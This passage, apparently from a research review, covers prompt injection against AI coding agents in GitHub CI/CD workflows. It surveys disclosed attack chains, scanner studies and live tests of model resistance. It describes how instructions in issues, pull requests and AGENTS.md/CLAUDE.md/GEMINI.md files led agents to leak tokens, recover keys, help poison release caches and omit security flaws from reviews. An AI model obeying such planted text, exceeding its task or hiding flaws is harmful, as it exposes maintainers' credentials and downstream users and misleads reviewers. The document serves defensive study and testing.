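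PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* lists the Gemini flaw as affecting versions of the tool before 0.39.1 and of the action before 0.1.22. It describes a different attack, in which a settings file in the repository could run commands before the agent's sandbox started. This attack is closer to a malicious `CLAUDE.md` or Makefile than to text in an issue.

OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues in the Codex repository ran two agents in sequence. The first read an issue written by a stranger and had no credential for changing the repository. An ordinary program checked its answer, and then the second agent, which held a GitHub token, applied the label. But both agents worked in the same folder. The first agent could be steered into writing an `AGENTS.md` file there, which the second loaded as guidance from the project's owners. The program approved the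 first agent's answer because nothing was wrong with it. According to the notes, OpenAI had given the first agent no tools, but it must have had some way to write a file for the attack to work. OpenAI later gave the two agents separate jobs and separate copies of the code.

Two weeks after the conference, Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* described another attack that began in the Gemini CLI repository, this one reaching Google's cloud. A public issue led to commands running on the runner, where a file held a credential for a cloud account. That account could impersonate others, which gave the researchers editor rights over a whole cloud project. This went further than the cloud token leak that Daelman had thought possible eight months earlier.

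Google told the researchers that the project was a sandbox used only for Gemini CLI's triage, which limits what an attacker could have gained. But the excessive permission came from the setup that Google's official action provided, so Pillar Security argued that customers who followed the same instructions could have the same weakness in projects that held something valuable.

### From OpenAI's labelling bot to its npm package

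The most recent demonstration used the Codex labelling bot, which Wang and colleagues had already criticised. Worty and Madder (2026) reported in November, in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, that they had got from an issue to the pipeline that publishes Codex on npm, even though OpenAI had limited the bot's agent to a read-only token.

The issue's text made the agent run commands inside its sandbox. The researchers then broke out of the sandbox through a weakness elsewhere on the runner and read secrets from memory. They used these secrets to poison the build cache, which gave them control over what the pipeline could publish. Developers download the package millions of times a month. The researchers did not go on to attack those users, and OpenAI allowed them to publish their account.

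This is much the same path Khan mapped out at Cline, with a sandbox escape added. As at Angular, a read-only token didn't protect the cache. GitHub's June 2026 restrictions are meant to protect it.

Worty and Madder work for Depi, whose scanning product had flagged the workflow. Depi's customers had reported the warning as a false positive because they couldn't believe Codex would be vulnerable.

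### Routes and evidence

The table sorts the main cases by the route the text took and by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Case | Route | Researchers' test | Outside support | Observed exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPwnd | Prompt-to-agent | Private copy of Google's repository | Google fixed the workflow | None reported |
| Comment and Control | Prompt-to-agent | Three vendors' agents | All three vendors confirmed it | None reported |
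| Bot-account check | Past the caller gate, then prompt-to-agent | Anthropic's triage workflow | Anthropic fixed the gate | Only of workflows deliberately open to everyone |
| Claude's file-reading tool | Prompt-to-agent | Microsoft's lab | Anthropic blocked the files | None reported for this flaw, but Microsoft saw injection attempts on several vendors' agents |
| GitLost | Prompt-to-agent | Noma's own repositories | A public record of the run | None confirmed by September 2026 |
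| Novee, Claude Code and Gemini CLI | Prompt-to-agent | The vendors' own workflows | Both vendors changed their products | Not widespread at disclosure |
| Novee, Codex | Prompt-to-agent, then instruction file | OpenAI's duplicate finder | OpenAI split the workflow | Not widespread at disclosure |
| Pillar's cloud attack | Prompt-to-agent, then a cloud credential | A Google cloud project | Google said the project was a sandbox | None reported |
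| Depi, Codex | Prompt-to-agent, then cache poisoning | OpenAI's release pipeline | OpenAI allowed publication | None reported |

Every case begins with a prompt-to-agent flaw, and none depends on a prompt-to-script flaw like the ones Wang and colleagues found. One likely reason is that a later script can usually do only one narrow thing with a model's answer, such as apply a label, whereas an agent with tools can search the runner for something worth stealing.

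Real attacks are much harder to find than tests. The Cline attack is the most serious, although the evidence for its first step is circumstantial. RyotaK includes it in the timeline and writes that attackers had exploited variants of the misconfiguration before June 2026. hackerbot-claw tried to steer ambient-code's reviewer and failed. The hidden commands that Radware found in 61 repositories were meant for a shell, not a model. Owen (2026) adds in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* that most of the posts containing them appeared within 43 minutes on September 1, and that Radware found evidence of commands running in only two cases. Attackers evidently still think script injection is worth trying. Successful prompt injection may also be harder to spot, since a credential can leak through a log or an issue that the attacker later edits.

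Most of these reports come from companies that sell security products or testing. Aikido first suggests that readers scan their repositories with its own product, and Depi presents its discovery as proof that its scanner works. The technical findings are fairly easy to trust because the vendors usually confirmed them or changed their software. The claims about scale deserve more caution, because Google's reply to Pillar suggested less damage than the researchers' headline did, and nobody outside Aikido can check the five companies it left unnamed.

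## How common are the flaws, and can scanners find them?

Two groups of academics have counted vulnerable workflows and published their methods. In *ARGUS*, Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues (2023) searched almost 2.8 million ordinary workflows for script injection. Wang and colleagues searched 13,392 workflows that use AI actions. Both groups used taint analysis to look for injection flaws in code without running it.

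### Following text from source to sink

For a taint analysis, researchers list the sources, which are values an outsider can control, such as an issue's title. They also list the sinks, which are places where such a value could do harm, such as a shell script. A program marks every source as tainted and follows it through the workflow. When a step copies a tainted value into a variable, a file or an output, the program marks the copy as well. It raises an alert if a tainted value reaches a sink without first passing a safeguard, such as a check that the value is a number.

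A simpler scanner only looks for known mistakes, such as an issue's title inside a `run` script. It misses text that reaches a script indirectly, as in a workflow that Muralee and colleagues found in the repository of Dynamo, a project with 1,300 stars. The workflow put an issue's body in an environment variable, passed it to an action that replaced double quotation marks with hyphens, and pasted the result into a shell script. An attacker could no longer close the string, but could still make the shell run a command inside it. To find this flaw, a scanner has to track the issue's body through the action, whose output contains most of its input.

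### ARGUS: ordinary workflows in late 2022

Muralee and colleagues collected 2,778,483 workflows from about a million public repositories in November and December 2022. Their program, ARGUS, also analysed 31,725 versions of the actions that these workflows called. For each version, it recorded which inputs could reach a command or an output, and used this record whenever a workflow called the action. It could not analyse the 30% of actions that run in Docker containers.

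ARGUS raised alerts on 27,465 workflows, about 1% of the total. The researchers sorted these by what an attacker could gain and then checked some by hand.

| Severity | What an attacker could do | Alerts | Checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Reach write access or secrets without a maintainer's approval | 3,643 | 3,643 | 3,322 |
| Medium | Reach write access or secrets if a maintainer first approves something | 7,443 | 1,000 | 985 |
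| Low | Run commands, but with no write access or secrets to reach | 16,379 | 1,000 | 991 |

The paper's count of 4,307 workflows with critical flaws is the sum of the confirmed high and medium cases. It covers only what the researchers checked, so it is not an estimate for the whole collection. If the unchecked medium alerts were as accurate as the checked ones, the total would be about 10,650, or 0.4% of all the workflows.

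The researchers checked for missed flaws by reading 100 randomly chosen workflows that ARGUS had classified as safe, and found none. That sample is small for such a large collection. Even if ARGUS had missed flaws in 2% of the workflows it classified as safe, or about 55,000, a sample of 100 would have included no flawed workflows about one time in eight.

The low category looks less harmless now than it did in 2023, when Muralee and colleagues wrote that these flaws had no impact on the repository. The Angular workflow that Khan exploited in December 2025 also had a read-only token and no secrets, but Khan used the build cache to get a bot's credentials. This wouldn't have worked for every flaw in the category, since ordinary `pull_request` runs save to a separate part of the cache.

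ARGUS also found 80 actions that were themselves vulnerable. One read the issue's title directly from GitHub's event record and put it in a shell command. The 64 workflows that used this action, including one at Tencent, did not have to mention the title, so a maintainer who checked only the workflow file would have seen nothing wrong, as with Atlassian's Jira actions.

### What CodeQL's workflow support added

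GitHub already had a CodeQL query for script injection in workflows. Muralee and colleagues gave it their own list of sources and sinks, and it found 1,527 of the 4,307 critical flaws.

GitHub later replaced this query with much broader support, including taint tracking, basic parsing of Bash scripts and 18 new queries. Its researchers went through thousands of popular actions and recorded which ones introduce outside text, pass it on or run it. The new queries also cover pwn requests, cache poisoning and artifacts from untrusted runs, which ARGUS did not look for.

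One flaw they found was in a workflow for Azure CLI, Microsoft's command-line tool for its cloud. The workflow put a pull request's title in an environment variable, as the standard fix requires. A script then built a message from the title and wrote it to a file that sets environment variables for later steps. If the message ran over several lines, an attacker could set extra variables and use them to access the workflow's secrets.

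GitHub tested the queries on thousands of open source projects and reported more than 90 flaws in over 75 workflows. It did not choose the projects at random, so these figures can't show how common the flaws were. GitHub (2025) made the queries generally available in April 2025 and listed missing limits on the workflow token among the most frequent findings.

The queries still need adjusting. Until August 2026, one query could raise a false alert when the outside text came from one trigger and the privileges from another, although the two would never occur in the same run. GitHub (2026) changed the query to require that both come from the same trigger.

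### What counts as tainted after a model has read it?

Wang and colleagues extended taint analysis to model-driven workflows with a program called TaintAWI. They collected 1,033 actions classed as AI-assisted, either by GitHub's Marketplace or through their own searches, and found 13,392 public workflows that used them across 10,792 repositories.

Ordinary taint analysis works well for prompt-to-agent flaws, because it can treat the agent's prompt as one more sink. Prompt-to-script flaws are harder to trace. Taint analysis follows copies of the input, but a model may answer an issue with a single word that doesn't appear in it. The analysis then has no copy to follow and can't trace the issue's influence past the prompt.

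TaintAWI therefore treats all of a model's output as tainted if any tainted text enters the prompt, and it tracks that output through later steps. In OpenAI's labelling bot, for example, it tracks the issue's text into the prompt and then the model's list of labels into the job that applies them. It raises an alert only if the output reaches something that can have an effect, such as a shell command or a request to GitHub.

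This rule overstates the influence of outside text, which often doesn't change a model's answer. But without the rule, TaintAWI found only 103 of the flaws that the researchers confirmed.

### 496 flaws, mostly from issues

TaintAWI raised 519 alerts. Wang and colleagues reviewed all of them and judged 496 exploitable, in 440 repositories. Others had already reported 153 of these flaws, but maintainers had not yet fixed them. The remaining 343 were previously unknown.

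Of the 496 workflows, 419 had prompt-to-script flaws and 103 had prompt-to-agent flaws, including 26 that had both. In most cases, then, an attack would reach a later step through a model's answer.

The outside text came from an issue's title or body in 429 cases, or 86%. Pull request text played a part in 50, comments or reviews in 24, and branch names or commit details in 18. In the actions that ARGUS analysed, by contrast, about three quarters of the sources were branch names and only 4% were issue titles. This is probably because people install AI bots to read issues, while ordinary build scripts have more use for a branch name. GitHub's decision to block `pull_request_target` by default leaves most of the flaws in place, because it does not affect workflows that start when someone opens an issue.

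One action, GitHub's `actions/ai-inference`, accounted for 393 of the 496 cases. It sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. The model has no tools, so a workflow that uses this action can't have a prompt-to-agent flaw, only a prompt-to-script one. The other actions account for 103 cases, the same as the number of prompt-to-agent flaws, so nearly every workflow with only a prompt-to-script flaw appears to have used `ai-inference`. The finding that most flaws pass through a model's answer therefore largely reflects this one action and how people use it.

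Such concentration is common in GitHub Actions. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) cites an earlier study of 68,000 repositories in which most reuse also involved a small set of actions.

### An answer as code and an answer as a decision

Some of the 419 prompt-to-script flaws occur because workflows paste the model's answer directly into a shell script. Passing the answer through an environment variable would fix them. Copies of GitHub's old template for summarising issues have this flaw and caused 93 of TaintAWI's alerts.

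Other workflows use the model's answer to decide what to do, such as which issue to label. An environment variable doesn't protect these workflows, so they have to check the answer themselves. Google's example workflow for its Gemini action didn't check the issue number, and Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows that used the example or a close variant.

The study's figures don't separate these two mistakes. Of the 496 flaws, 391 could change something on GitHub, such as a label or a comment, 307 could lead to a shell command or another tool running, and 81 could write files. These groups overlap, and running a command isn't always serious, since a script that applies a label also runs one. So the total includes bots that could only mislabel an issue as well as workflows in which a stranger could take over the runner. This may be why researchers have found so many prompt-to-script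 flaws but have mostly demonstrated attacks on agents.

### Who can start the model?

TaintAWI found a path from outside text to a sink in 881 workflows before accounting for who could start each one. In 362 of them (41%), a check kept outsiders from using the path. Most of these checks came from the AI action. Only 56 workflows had an effective check written by their maintainers, such as a condition on the user's role in the project.

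Only 21 of the 1,033 actions had a caller gate. Among the ten most widely used, only Anthropic's `claude-code-action` and OpenAI's `codex-action` had one. For five of these actions, the table shows how many workflows used each one and how many flaws Wang and colleagues confirmed. The percentages come from dividing their counts.

| Action | Workflows | Confirmed flaws | Share | Caller gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
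| `claude-code-action` | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |
| `codex-action` | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| `claude-code-base-action` | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| `run-gemini-cli` | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| `ai-inference` | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |

The two actions with a gate had the lowest shares, as one would expect if the gates work. But the difference may also come from what people use each action for. A bot that summarises every new issue has to accept text from strangers, whereas many projects only want Claude to respond to their own members.

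TaintAWI may also have missed more flaws in workflows that use agents. Its sources are fields in GitHub's event record, so it can trace an issue's body into a prompt. If the prompt contains only the issue's number and the agent fetches the text itself, TaintAWI can't trace that text. Anthropic's triage workflow, which RyotaK attacked, had Claude fetch the issue this way. The sources also don't include instruction files that arrive with a pull request.

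### What four other scanners found

Wang and colleagues ran four other scanners on the same workflows. Two of them, Prompt Injection Scanner and Aikido's rules for the scanner OpenGrep, look for risky patterns in AI workflows. The other two, ARGUS and CodeQL, do not identify prompts by default, so the researchers specified which settings of each action contained one.

| Scanner | Alerts | Prompt-to-agent flaws found (of 103) | Prompt-to-script flaws found (of 419) |
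|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 0 |
| CodeQL, with prompts added | 1,486 | 76 | 0 |
| Aikido's OpenGrep rules | 1,658 | 73 | 0 |
| ARGUS, with prompts added | 831 | 66 | 0 |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 103 | 419 |

The zeros make the scanners look weaker than they are, because the researchers did not give ARGUS or CodeQL the rule that a model's answer is tainted. Without that rule, neither could follow an answer into a later script. All four scanners could detect prompt-to-agent flaws, and each found between 64% and 76% of the confirmed cases.

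The other scanners' larger problem was false alarms. Wang and colleagues checked 400 alerts that only those scanners had raised and found 13 real flaws. A maintainer using one of these scanners would have to read many alerts to find a flaw of this kind.

Scanner developers have since added rules for prompts. sisaku-security's *AI Action Prompt Injection Rule* flags outside text that a workflow puts directly into an AI action's prompt. It lists three affected actions, not including `ai-inference`. In July 2026, GitHub released CodeQL 2.26.0 with a query for user text that reaches a model's system prompt, the standing instructions from a developer. The query covers JavaScript and TypeScript applications. In the same release, GitHub made only minor corrections to the workflow queries.

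### How far can the count be trusted?

Wang and colleagues call a flaw exploitable if they read the workflow and concluded that an outsider could use it. They did not test this by attacking the 496 projects, so some of the workflows may be hard to exploit in practice, for example because a secret is missing or the model does not follow the injected text.

The maintainers' replies give some outside support. The researchers prioritised 187 of the 343 unknown flaws, choosing those in repositories that had at least one star or had run a workflow successfully. For 102 of these they found no private way to report the flaw, so they first asked the maintainers to provide one. They sent full reports for the other 85. They received 26 replies, and in 24 the maintainers accepted the flaw or reported a fix. The remaining 156 unknown flaws were apparently in repositories with no stars and no successful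 runs, so many of those workflows may never have worked.

The count is also based on TaintAWI's own alerts, so the program by definition scores 496 out of 496 in the comparison. The 13 extra flaws in the sample of 400 show that the true total is higher, though not by how much. The comparison between ARGUS and GitHub's older query has the same weakness.

In the 2026 study, 3.7% of the workflows had a confirmed flaw, against 0.16% in the ARGUS study, but the difference doesn't measure how much danger AI adds. For ARGUS, Muralee and colleagues searched every workflow they could collect, most of which probably never handled outside text in a risky way. For the 2026 study, Wang and colleagues searched only workflows that already used an AI action. The two teams also looked for different flaws, more than three years apart, and one team left most of its medium alerts unchecked. A fair comparison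 would count both kinds of flaw in the same set of workflows.

### Adoption and GitHub's AI scanners

The number of exposed projects also depends on how many use these tools. Wang and colleagues found `claude-code-action` alone in 5,212 public workflows. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) later found `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` in the main folder of 5,998 of 22,854 popular, active repositories (26%) as of October 16, 2026. These projects already have a file that a CI agent might load and that a pull request could change. The 26% figure doesn't measure how many projects run an agent in CI, because developers also use these files with agents on their own computers.

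GitHub now also looks for flaws with a group of AI features called AI Scan. The most relevant is AI applications scanning, which detects risks such as indirect prompt injection in AI applications and agents, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions come from material the model reads, such as an issue, rather than from its user. Maintainers have to turn this feature on separately from the general scan of pull requests.

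That general scan became generally available on October 15, 2026, and covers languages that CodeQL does not, including Bash, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026). Its findings can't block a merge, and it skips pull requests from forks. On October 28, GitHub released a preview version that searches a whole repository, so it can also examine code that nobody has changed for years (*AI Scan for repositories in public preview*, 2026).

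A model that scans pull requests could be a target for prompt injection. GitHub's scan of pull requests uses its own prompts and ignores instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which blocks the attack that Isbarov and colleagues used to mislead AI reviewers. The model still has to read the code and comments in the pull request, and these could also contain injected instructions.

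## Do newer models resist the attacks in live tests?

A scanner can show that a stranger's text reaches a model, but not whether the model will follow instructions in that text. Isbarov and colleagues tested this with GitInject, an open-source program they published in June 2026 and later revised. It runs real workflows on GitHub, with working credentials and the vendors' own sandboxes.

For each test, GitInject creates a repository, adds a workflow, and opens an issue or pull request containing the attack. When the workflow finishes, GitInject checks the outcome and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for the model calls.

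The researchers tested five workflows from four providers. Two used Claude, one to review pull requests and one to triage issues, and the others used Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline. The researchers kept the vendors' published configurations, except that they switched the Gemini workflow to `pull_request_target` so it could use its key on pull requests from forks. Workflows like these are common. In September 2026, a GitHub code search returned about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned Anthropic's action, 2,200 that mentioned OpenAI's and 1,600 that mentioned Google's.

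The study names eleven attacks. Six are versions of two basic attacks, each adapted to three vendors' instruction files (`CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` and `GEMINI.md`). One basic attack is meant to steal a credential, and the other to make an AI reviewer overlook a flaw. Four more attacks put instructions in the text of an issue or pull request, and the last is meant to run up the owner's bill. The researchers ran each attack five times on each model they tested it on.

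Where possible, GitInject looked for evidence in the repository, such as a token in a public comment. An injected instruction can't mislead that kind of check. A misleading review leaves no such evidence, so a Gemini model judged the reviews and the researchers read every verdict.

### Results by model

The table shows how many attacks worked against each model. The GPT models faced fewer attacks in ordinary text because the Codex workflow handled only pull requests.

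| Model | Attacks that worked in issue or pull request text | Attacks that worked in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
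| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every instruction in the text of an issue or pull request. Seven of the nine followed instructions in an instruction file, and both attacks succeeded against each of those seven.

The two exceptions, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, were the newest models from their companies in the study. Older models followed the malicious files in the same workflows, so the change of model seems to explain the resistance. The researchers could not tell whether it came from greater ability, different training or a different system prompt. Google's newest model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed both files, so maintainers can't assume that an upgrade will solve the problem.

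The table leaves out the attack that runs up the owner's bill. It worked against Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three models tested in the vendors' own review workflows. A stranger fills a pull request's description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and gets the model to write a very long answer. With Opus 4.7, each pull request cost the owner $1.11. When the model refused, the run still cost $0.32 because the model had to read the text first. These sums are small, but the attacker pays nothing and can open more pull requests.

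Isbarov and colleagues report that every provider was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The evidence is weakest for Cline because its agent was running GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Text in an issue made that agent publicly list the owner's private repositories.

### The same instruction by two routes

To test whether the difference between the table's two columns arose because the instruction files contained more persuasive text, the researchers gave the same models the same instructions in a pull request's description. This made 14 comparisons, two for each of the seven models that followed instruction files. In ten, the attack worked from the file but failed from the description. In the other four, two with GPT-4o mini and one with each of the two Gemini Flash models, it worked from both.

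In one of these tests, the instructions were to recover a Gemini key from another process on the runner. All three Gemini models refused in every run when the instructions were in the pull request's description, but complied in every run when the same instructions were in `GEMINI.md`.

### Making a reviewer overlook a flaw

In judgement manipulation, an attacker tries to change what an AI reviewer concludes. The attack succeeds if the reviewer omits a flaw it would otherwise have reported, even if the reviewer never runs a command or reveals a credential.

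GitInject's example was the timing flaw that Claude reported only when the pull request had no instruction file. The attacker's comment above the faulty line falsely claimed that the comparison took constant time. The instruction file gave a plausible reason not to flag such comparisons by saying that a separate security team checked them.

The instruction looks like an ordinary division of work, and a new employee might follow it too. A model can't safely refuse every such rule, because some projects do have separate security reviews. Isbarov and colleagues point out that an instruction file would be of little use if the agent were free to ignore it. The study did not test whether Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 would follow a similar rule from a project's real owners, so it is unclear whether they recognised the attack or were just less willing to follow instruction files.

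The researchers also put a version of the attack in the pull request's description, disguised as a notice from an internal audit. It worked against GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models, but not against the other six models tested.

This type of attack is hard to notice afterwards because a misleading review looks like any other favourable review, whereas a stolen token may turn up in a log or be used from an unfamiliar address. It was also the attack that still worked under GitInject's limits on tools and credentials. But the study used only one, fairly subtle flaw, so it doesn't show whether an instruction file could hide an obvious backdoor.

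### Other platforms and other wording

GitLab and Hugging Face also host code and can run agents on proposed changes. The researchers wrote a Claude Code workflow for each and repeated two attacks, the token theft and the misleading review. When the instructions were in `CLAUDE.md`, both attacks worked in all five runs on both platforms, as they had on GitHub.

When the injected instructions were in the pull request's description, both attacks failed on GitLab, but on Hugging Face the token theft worked in all five runs and the misleading review worked in one. The researchers suspect that the agent on Hugging Face gave the description as much authority as the instruction file, but they did not confirm this. They did not test GitLab's own AI product, so these results apply only to the workflows they wrote.

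Rewording the attack didn't change the outcome by either route. All 20 reworded instruction files worked against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while all 20 reworded versions in a pull request's description failed. Each version ran only once, but the consistency makes it unlikely that the original results depended on a few particular phrases.

### Why simulations missed the attacks

Running a live workflow is slow, so researchers often test agents in a simulation, where a program imitates the tools and returns made-up results. Isbarov and colleagues compared GitInject with three such benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, using 69 combinations of attack, model and task. The attack had succeeded on GitHub in 14 of these combinations and failed in 55.

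| Benchmark | Real successes missed (of 14) | Real failures wrongly predicted to succeed (of 55) | Overall agreement with GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 | 8 | 74% |
| InjecAgent | 14 | 0 | 80% |
| ToolEmu | 14 | 0 | 80% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu had the highest agreement even though they detected none of the successful attacks. Most attacks in the set fail, so a benchmark that always predicts failure will be right 80% of the time.

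The simulations gave wrong results because they did not reproduce the runner. On GitHub, the checkout action may save the workflow token to disk, where an agent can read it. In a simulation, the model may follow the attacker's instruction to read that file, but the simulated shell returns nothing because the file does not exist. The benchmark then records a failed attack even though the model complied.

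The opposite error occurred when a simulation left out a protection. A real sandbox may hide a credential from the agent's commands or block connections to outside servers. If the simulation lacks these protections, an attack can succeed there but fail on GitHub.

Another example involved an agent that repairs failed tests. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks, one of which hid instructions in a test's error message so that the agent would move a release label to unreviewed code. This worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From a fork, the workflow never started, because it checked a field that GitHub leaves empty for pull requests from forks. An outsider could not have used the attack, and the researchers dropped it from their results.

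The comparison shows that a vendor can't rely on a general simulation to establish that a CI bot is safe. It doesn't show how these benchmarks perform elsewhere, because they were not designed for CI and most of the tasks were chosen because they depended on files, credentials or barriers that the simulations lacked.

### What five runs can show

Every combination of attack, workflow and model on GitHub gave the same result in all five runs. But five failures in a row do not prove that an attack never works. Isbarov and colleagues calculated 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate the range of success rates that fit a small sample. If an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper end of the range is:

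3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

An attack that failed in all five runs may still have a true success rate as high as about 43%. An attack with that rate would fail five times in a row in about 6% of such tests. Similarly, an attack that worked in all five runs may have a true success rate as low as 57%.

Rates near 43% are probably rare in this study. It lists 54 combinations of attack, workflow and model, and if many had middling success rates, some would have produced mixed results. Low rates are much harder to rule out, because the formula requires about 380 runs without a success to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

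The results for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are encouraging, but each model faced only two instruction-file attacks. An attacker who knew which model a project used could keep changing the instructions until they worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to follow hackerbot-claw's two instruction files, which also suggests that newer models are more cautious, but those files contained different instructions from GitInject's.

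### A competition with 272,000 attempts

A much larger test covered AI agents in general. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

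In each scenario, a participant wrote text for one place that an attacker could plausibly control, such as a web page, an email or a pull request description. The text had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. The website hid the models' names so that participants wouldn't favour well-known targets.

Attacks succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded less often against coding agents (2.5%) than against agents that used other software tools (4.8%). For most of the models, the researchers had switched off the extra reasoning that many can do before answering.

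These rates overstate the danger in one respect, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. They understate it in two others, because they count every early experiment as a failed attempt and exclude cases in which the agent took the harmful action but then revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, took the harmful action in roughly 16% of cases, almost twice its official rate. The excluded cases matter in a CI pipeline, where a stolen token is just as useful to the thief even if the agent mentions the theft afterwards.

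Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, even for the strongest models, so participants weren't running out of ideas. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks, but participants still found one that worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on other models. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on other models, while none of those taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models after small changes.

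In the competition, attacks succeeded in only 1.0% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. In GitInject, both models followed both malicious instruction files every time. These results aren't directly comparable, because the competition includes thousands of rough drafts and GitInject used finished attacks. Even so, a maintainer who chose Sonnet 4.5 for its low competition rate would have had no protection against GitInject's two instruction-file attacks.

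### Figures for newer models

AI companies have since reported further improvements. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of the company's indirect injection attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. OpenAI also reported results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks from this year's competitions. The benchmark estimates how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

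*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, from The Decoder, reports an attack success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test. For coding agents, Digital Applied (2026) quotes a rate of 0.41% from Claude Fable 5's system card, in a test where attackers adapted their methods and had 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives attack success rates, so lower figures are better.

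| Model | Company's own test | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77%, several kinds of agent | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21%, several kinds of agent | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09%, coding | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.41%, coding | The lowest result up to June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0%, browsing | 2.0% |

Comparisons within a company are more reliable than those between companies, which may have used different safeguards or versions of the benchmark. In OpenAI's results, the attack success rate fell about eighteenfold in the company's own test but only about threefold in Gray Swan's. One possible reason is that OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train Astra and to run its own test, whereas Gray Swan's attacks came from an outside competition.

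TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that OpenAI's percentages do not measure the chance of a real breach, which also depends on what the agent can reach and how often someone attacks it.

Progress has not been steady. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026, according to VentureBeat. Three months later, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 2.09% of the time, though the two tests may have differed. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview in the company's coding tests.

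The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat's article reports that no attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment, but a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time in a graphical interface. After 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Similarly, a good result for a coding agent on a developer's computer may be a poor guide to how well a bot that reviews strangers' pull requests resists attacks.

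None of these figures separates instruction files from other injected text, the distinction that mattered most in GitInject. OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions, but an agent's software may load a stranger's `AGENTS.md` as one of those higher-priority instructions.

Nobody appears to have published results from rerunning GitInject's live tests on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or the Fable models. Anthropic released the latest Fable model, Fable 5.2, in November 2026.

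Anyone can now run such a test, because Isbarov and colleagues released their attacks along with GitInject after the vendors had time to respond. Vendors may have used those attacks to train newer models or adjust their workflows, so a convincing repeat would need new instructions as well as the original ones. It would also need many more than five runs of each.

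## Do access checks, quoting and narrower permissions still protect the pipeline?

Whether a model refuses an injected instruction depends on the model, the instruction's wording and where it appears. GitHub or the runner enforces most of the older CI defences, so they don't depend on the model's judgement. But developers designed these defences for shell scripts and build tools, and some protect much less when a model reads the text.

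### Quoting and its substitutes

Putting outside text in an environment variable stops script injection in the script that reads it, and takes only a line or two. It works equally well for text that a model wrote. OpenAI's sample review bot uses an environment variable to pass Codex's answer to the script that posts it, as GitHub (2023) recommended for issue titles, so a quotation mark in the answer can't change that script.

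In prompts, maintainers use delimiters and warnings instead of quoting. A Gemini prompt file from Flutter, Google's app-building toolkit, tells the model to wrap anything it reads from a file in delimiters. But the model has already read the text by the time it adds the delimiters, and nothing outside the model checks that it adds them.

Microsoft recommends a system prompt that lists each kind of outside text, declares all of it untrusted, and tells the agent to refuse anything beyond its one task. Microsoft expects this to block simple attacks and make the agent more predictable, and treats it as an extra layer of defence. Such a warning takes almost no effort to add, but maintainers may trust it too much. Many of the vulnerable workflows that Wang and colleagues found relied on one.

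### Giving the agent only an issue number

Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent only an issue number. This keeps outside text out of the maintainers' prompt, so a stranger can't imitate the prompt's headings or close its delimiters. The agent receives the issue's text as a tool result, which a model trained on an instruction hierarchy should give less authority than the prompt.

But the model still receives the same text. In Anthropic's triage workflow, Claude fetched the issue itself, and RyotaK still got Claude to reveal credentials. The change could also remove TaintAWI's alert even though a stranger could still influence the agent.

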